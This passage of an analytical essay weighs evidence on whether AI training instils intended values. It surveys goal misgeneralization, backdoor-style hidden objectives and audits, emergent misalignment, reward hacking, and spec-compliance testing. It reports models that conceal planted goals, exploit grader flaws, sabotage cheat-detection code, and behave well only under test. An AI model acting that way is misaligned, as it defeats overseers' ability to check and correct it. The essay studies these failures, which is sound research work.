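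The failure was also easy to fix. The agent did far better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level taught an agent to find them anywhere. An optimist can fairly blame the original failure on training data that varied too little, but the researchers knew what to vary because they had built the levels. A developer who wants an honest assistant may not know what else has always accompanied honesty in training and could be learned in its place.

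Writing down a reward doesn't settle every question about the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of cases. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the agent failed only if its designers had wanted it to reach lines. If they had decided after the test that they had wanted yellow things all along, they would have been choosing the goal to fit the result.

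Researchers still have to infer the achieved values from behaviour, as they do with people. The coin agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than simply going right. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests, which favoured going right. They could tell that the agent hadn't learned the intended goal without settling this, because it ignored the coin either way.

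### Objectives planted on purpose

Researchers can also deliberately choose a bad target, train a model to pursue it, and test whether others can identify it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in 2025. They gave a model documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit many of these flaws and to conceal this. The model learned the general aim of getting high scores from the graders, since it also exploited flaws described in the documents that it had not been trained to exploit.

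Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it. Three succeeded, but the fourth could only question the model and failed. The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so we can't tell from their success how much the weights helped.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did the same thing on a larger scale. They produced 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation, or secret loyalty to a particular country. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess. Every model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

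*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter standard, registered in advance, to 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The results also had to give confidence that it did so at least 20 percentage points more often than an ordinary model. Only seven of the 13 passed. This is compatible with the AuditBench result, because training can make a behaviour more common without making it dependable.

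These experiments support Noosphere89's claim that a reward system could instil almost any value, and they do so better than any human evidence could, because researchers can vary a model's training as they please. They have instilled flattery in one copy of a model and political loyalty in another, which suggests that training is at least flexible. That flexibility also means a developer could instil bad values by choosing badly or by describing the wrong thing by mistake.

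### Lessons that spread

A model can also learn something beyond exactly what its trainers asked for. Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case computer code with security holes. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

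Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes a comparison by Betley and colleagues. When they presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model seems to have responded to what the code implied about its writer as well as to the code itself.

How often such a model misbehaves depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. Treating 20% as the general rate would be much the same mistake as brain researchers make when they measure an effect only where they have already seen it.

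To find out how far the effect extends, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets. They used 3,202 test items to look for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out items on the subject each model was trained on, because a model trained to write insecure code that then writes malware is only applying what it was taught, unlike one that becomes hostile to humanity. Two models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in quite different ways.

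For 12 of the 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no misalignment. This favours the optimists, because it means that narrow training does not in itself corrupt a model, and the model's character seems to survive if the examples are good.

Developers don't always know when they are rewarding bad behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on a task. The researchers, led by Monte MacDiarmid, first gave a model documents that described ways to cheat. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were open to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on unrelated tests. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage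 the code about 12% of the time. Ordinary training on human feedback then made it behave well in chat-like conversations, but it still misbehaved in some longer tasks it carried out alone.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar pattern. Misalignment rose only in the runs where models learned to cheat.

The most encouraging part of this research is a remedy called *inoculation prompting*, which can prevent much of the damage with a single sentence. During training, developers add an instruction that permits the cheating, so that a model which cheats is doing as it was told. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained this way behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models exploited a loophole almost every time while such an instruction was present, and almost never once the researchers removed it.

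The paper concludes that the cheating depended on the prompt and had not become a deep part of the models. That is reassuring, but good behaviour could be just as shallow. *Shallow Beliefs* also tried to achieve the same protection by using documents to teach a model that cheating is compatible with being aligned. The model came to defend this view, even in debate and under hostile questioning, but holding it did not protect the model from emergent misalignment, much as people learn to state ideals more readily than they learn to follow them.

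### Models and their published rules

Some developers now publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and what Anthropic calls its constitution. Outsiders can check whether the models behave as described.

*BMMS* (2026) tested models under pressure on hard constraints, which are rules that the documents say a model should never break. GPT-4o broke the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec in 41.5% of cases, and GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, broke them in 31.7%. Two non-OpenAI models with no connection to the Model Spec broke the same rules less often, in 22.0% and 23.2% of cases.

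Both sides can use these figures. OpenAI's models clearly miss the target, and often. But one generation of development closed about half the gap between OpenAI's model and the unconnected models, as we would expect if developers learn from their mistakes.

The two unconnected models provide a baseline, similar to the coins collected by accident in CoinRun. They kept most of the rules without being trained on the document, presumably because other developers want similar things. So a model keeping a published rule doesn't by itself show that the training aimed at that rule was responsible. A better measure would be how much more faithfully a model follows its own developer's document than an unconnected model does, after adjusting for some documents being easier to follow. *BMMS* makes this kind of comparison and finds that every model it tested, including those unrelated to either company,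 scored better on Anthropic's constitution than on the Model Spec.

A model can fall so far short of its developer's standard that the developer changes its plans. Suppose a company requires its new model to stay reliably within the limits of what it is authorised to do, and shelves the release when internal tests show that the model doesn't.

The success argument is that a developer who tries to train a set of values into an AI will probably succeed. The company's tests found the problem before the public had the model, but this doesn't support the argument, because training had already failed by then.

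### How the circle can return

A written target makes it possible to avoid a circular result but doesn't guarantee it. People rarely read thousands of answers, so they usually use another model to grade them. If both models apply a rule in the same wrong way, the grader can approve answers that don't meet the written target.

In the main analysis of *SpecEval* (2025), the same model produced answers and judged whether they complied with its developer's specification. A model prone to flattery might, for example, classify its own flattery as politeness. The analysis found a gap of nearly 20% between developers in how consistently their models followed the developers' rules, but some models might have judged their own answers more leniently than others did.

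The researchers checked this by averaging the scores of three judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The scores hardly changed, which suggests that a judge's leniency towards itself was not the main cause of the finding. However, each developer's own judge still contributed a third of the average, and three models trained on much the same text may share some misreadings. The check still adds support for the finding, because the judges could have disagreed and didn't.

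Graders can make results unreliable even when nobody suspects them of favouritism. Nadaf used a large Qwen model to grade a smaller one and found that the grader used only about ten different scores on a 0 to 100 scale. Answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned, so the misalignment rate depended mostly on how often the grader gave one particular score. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which the reported rate shifted substantially when identical answers were regraded with a different grader or cut-off. In their own study, they use two graders from different model families and check whether their ranking of models holds when the cut-off changes.

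The evidence can also become circular again if a developer rewrites the document to fit the model. Suppose a company finds that its assistant flatters people, and drops the rule against flattery. The assistant will then score better without behaving any differently. Outsiders can detect this by continuing to test against the old document, or by checking whether unrelated models also score better on the new one.

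*BMMS* tested GPT-4o against a version of the Model Spec from December 2025, about 16 months after the version of the model it used. OpenAI plainly didn't write the rules to make that model look good, since it broke them in 41.5% of cases. But OpenAI also could not have trained it on that version of the spec, so some of the violations may reflect a change in what OpenAI wanted rather than a failure to achieve it. *BMMS* included GPT-5.5 because it is a fairer test.

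Even when the target is set independently of the result, a model that recognises a test can adjust its behaviour to meet the target. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while the tests lasted. The legal limit was set independently, but the cars met it only in the laboratory. This differs from the problem with the human evidence, where optimists derived the target from the result.

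This matters even if the model isn't scheming. After training on human feedback, Anthropic's cheating model behaved well in conversation but not everywhere, so it would have passed a test that consisted only of conversations. Domingues and colleagues point to other remedies that appear to work on standard tests but leave models misaligned when a particular cue is present. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* adds that developers can only simulate the situation that matters most, in which an AI has a real opportunity to subvert humanity. Their theory may imply that the simulation is accurate, but first theories often fail in practice, and the developers might not get another try.

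### Do people learn as networks do?

The results so far concern AI. Noosphere89 used them to support a claim about humans, so we need some reason to think that what holds for a neural network also holds for a child.

Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that human value formation is not that complex, and that its principles are not very different from those of current deep learning. Both a child and a network begin with little knowledge of the world and adjust a vast number of connections in response to experience. Both also end up with drives that nobody specified. A critic who disagreed with much of an essay by Pope and Belrose accepted this last point, arguing that the human reward system does not hard-code empathy or revenge, and that AI systems likewise acquire drives that are not the best way to satisfy their training signal.

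Language models learn mostly by predicting text, and some human behaviour looks like prediction too. A commenter on Byrnes's reply suggested that people often do what they would expect someone like them to do. This would explain why describing oneself differently can change one's behaviour so much. For example, a woman who decides she was never lazy and only lacked the right tools may start to behave quite differently.

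If that is right, emergent misalignment may have a human counterpart. On one account that Nadaf discusses, a model treats bad training examples as evidence about what kind of author it is, and changes its behaviour everywhere to match. An instruction that permits cheating might prevent this change in roughly the way an excuse protects a person's self-image. The employees in the wallet experiment may also have been guided by their idea of what kind of person they were. But the effect seems narrower in people. A plumber whose employer makes him cut corners may become less honest in general, but he doesn't usually start praising dictators. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism is at work in both cases.

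Byrnes thinks that the two kinds of learning differ in important ways. A language model imitates people because its first stage of training consists of prediction, whereas a boy imitates his older brother because he wants to be like him. Byrnes also distinguishes expecting something from wanting it, a distinction he thinks is built into the brain. Belrose denies that the distinction is so clean. The same commenter supported her with the example of police officers who shoot a suspect after he has surrendered because they were too focused on the possibility of having to shoot.

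The two sides also disagree about what human feedback corresponds to in human learning. In Pope and Belrose's analogy, developers act as the innate reward system. Byrnes objects that the people who rate an AI's answers express adult preferences, which come from decades of learning. A rater who prefers a funny answer, for example, applies an adult sense of humour. If Byrnes is right, the inborn drive behind laughter is very different and involves hormones and little-studied signals in the hypothalamus. Training on adult preferences might still work, and Byrnes says he might even agree that it captures them well, but its success would tell us little about how inborn drives turn into values.

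People also never stop learning, and Byrnes expects powerful AIs to keep working things out for years, as a company founder has to learn about hiring, office leases and local regulations when the need arises. Tests on such an AI would show only what it was like at the time. Belrose replied that developers can include continued learning in their experiments and see what happens. Another commenter observed that a person who reads something shocking in the newspaper doesn't change how she walks or whom she trusts, so knowledge about a mind doesn't become outdated as soon as that mind learns something. Byrnes agreed that a newspaper would probably be harmless, but said the better comparison is how a person's values change over several years.

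Surroundings may matter as much as the learning process. The critic who accepted the point about drives also noted that children grow up among many people of similar ability and have to get along with them. An AI that grew up among other AIs might learn, by the same process, to care about AIs rather than humans, in which case a close resemblance to human learning would not be reassuring.

A similar learning rule is not enough for Noosphere89's purpose. The agents that ran past the coin learned in the same way and from the same reward as the agents that found it, but the coin had been in different places during their training. If such a small change in experience can decide whether a learner acquires the intended goal, even proof that brains use gradient descent would leave most of the question unanswered. The child's rewards and experiences would also have to resemble the AI's, and these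 are what differ most between the two.

Belrose says her arguments hold even if future AI is nothing like a language model, as long as developers adjust the network directly and don't rely on carrots and sticks. But parents do rely on carrots and sticks, along with example and explanation, so her strongest reason for optimism about AI is a way in which training an AI differs from raising a child.

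### Seeing the weights and understanding them

That reason depends on what developers can learn or do with access to a network's weights. Byrnes agrees with Belrose that developers can read and change every weight, but adds that it might take decades to get a satisfying explanation of why a model answered "apple" and not "banana". He eventually proposed that everyone stop using the terms "white box" and "black box" because different fields mean different things by them.

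Several people thought Byrnes was too pessimistic about how long this would take. One expected researchers to have rigorous tools for such questions in well under a decade. Another suggested that we could often explain a model's answer by tracing it to the training examples that made it more likely, without decoding the network.

Belrose argued that developers don't need the explanation, because gradient descent lets them change a model's behaviour without knowing what each weight does. The innate reward system presumably works without any understanding of the brain, too. The commenter who made the tautology objection found this inadequate. They thought some measure computed from a network's weights and activity would probably identify the models that generalise as we want, but that finding it would take deep understanding. Noosphere89 thought the required understanding was "probably minimal",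 and identified this as a central disagreement between them.

The coin agent is a problem for Belrose's argument. Gradient descent had complete access to the agent's weights and very efficiently trained it to move to the right. Direct access lets a developer improve a network's score, but when two goals earn the same score, it doesn't ensure that the network learns the intended one.

Newer experiments test more directly whether having a model's weights helps people understand it. In AuditBench, an automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the investigator counted as successful if any guess was right.

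| What the investigator could use | Share of runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that wrote many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool worked without looking inside the models. Tools that did look inside helped with some of the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made little difference with models trained on demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the investigator, which sometimes failed to use helpful evidence it had. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools. For now, an auditor with access to a model's weights still can't reliably find out what the model has learned to hide.

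Nadaf's experiments are more favourable to Belrose. Nadaf studied the internal activity of an ordinary model and identified a small set of patterns associated with speaking as a reckless character. Suppressing those patterns throughout a bad fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while suppressing a random set of the same size changed nothing. Adding the patterns to a model with no bad training made it misaligned. Nadaf had identified these patterns before the failure occurred, which nobody could do with a child.

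But in the same work, such control was still far from complete. Suppressing the patterns also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf also tried editing the weights after the model had acquired the tendency, which is the most literal use of the access that Belrose describes, but none of the three attempts removed the tendency. These results come from a single model of modest size, and other models may be easier or harder to repair.

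### Rescue or replacement

Suppose, despite all this, that human learning is similar enough to AI training for results about one to apply to the other. An optimist could then argue that because AI training usually hits the targets developers write down, human learning probably hit its target too. This argument doesn't infer both the target and the result from human behaviour, so the tautology objection doesn't apply to it.

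The optimist wanted to use the human case to show that AI training is likely to succeed, but this argument starts by assuming that it does. To use invented numbers, someone who has seen AI training hit 60 of 100 written targets might give human learning a 60% chance of having hit its own target. Counting that estimate as a 101st case would leave the success rate at exactly 60%. The human case adds no evidence, and we could have drawn the same conclusion about AI directly from the AI results.

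The results from trained AI systems, Noosphere89's second body of evidence, are independent of human behaviour. But they concern a different learner with a different target, so they cannot identify the missing target of human learning either.

The human case would add something if it provided evidence about conditions the AI experiments didn't cover. Humans are generally intelligent, live for decades and sometimes gain power over others, whereas most of the models in these studies answered questions or played simple games. This difference is probably why the human argument appeals to optimists. But to use humans as evidence about what happens under those conditions, we would have to know that human learning succeeded under them, and experiments on less capable models can't establish that.

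AI results are also better evidence about some systems than others. Turner, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, is optimistic only about models that developers train mainly by prediction and then adjust lightly with human feedback, not those they deliberately train to act autonomously. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* bases its trust in current models mostly on their inability to seize power if they tried. It also describes how much of their ability comes from imitating people as somewhat reassuring, but expects this to count for less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

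Pessimists have a similar problem when they cite failures as evidence. Researchers who study misalignment often set out to produce it, by putting the coin in the same place every time or by choosing tasks that a model can cheat on. Their experiments show that training can fail to produce what developers intended, and sometimes why, but they can't be used to estimate how often training fails when developers are trying to prevent it. Tests against published specifications are better for estimating this, since developers did not design their models to fail them.
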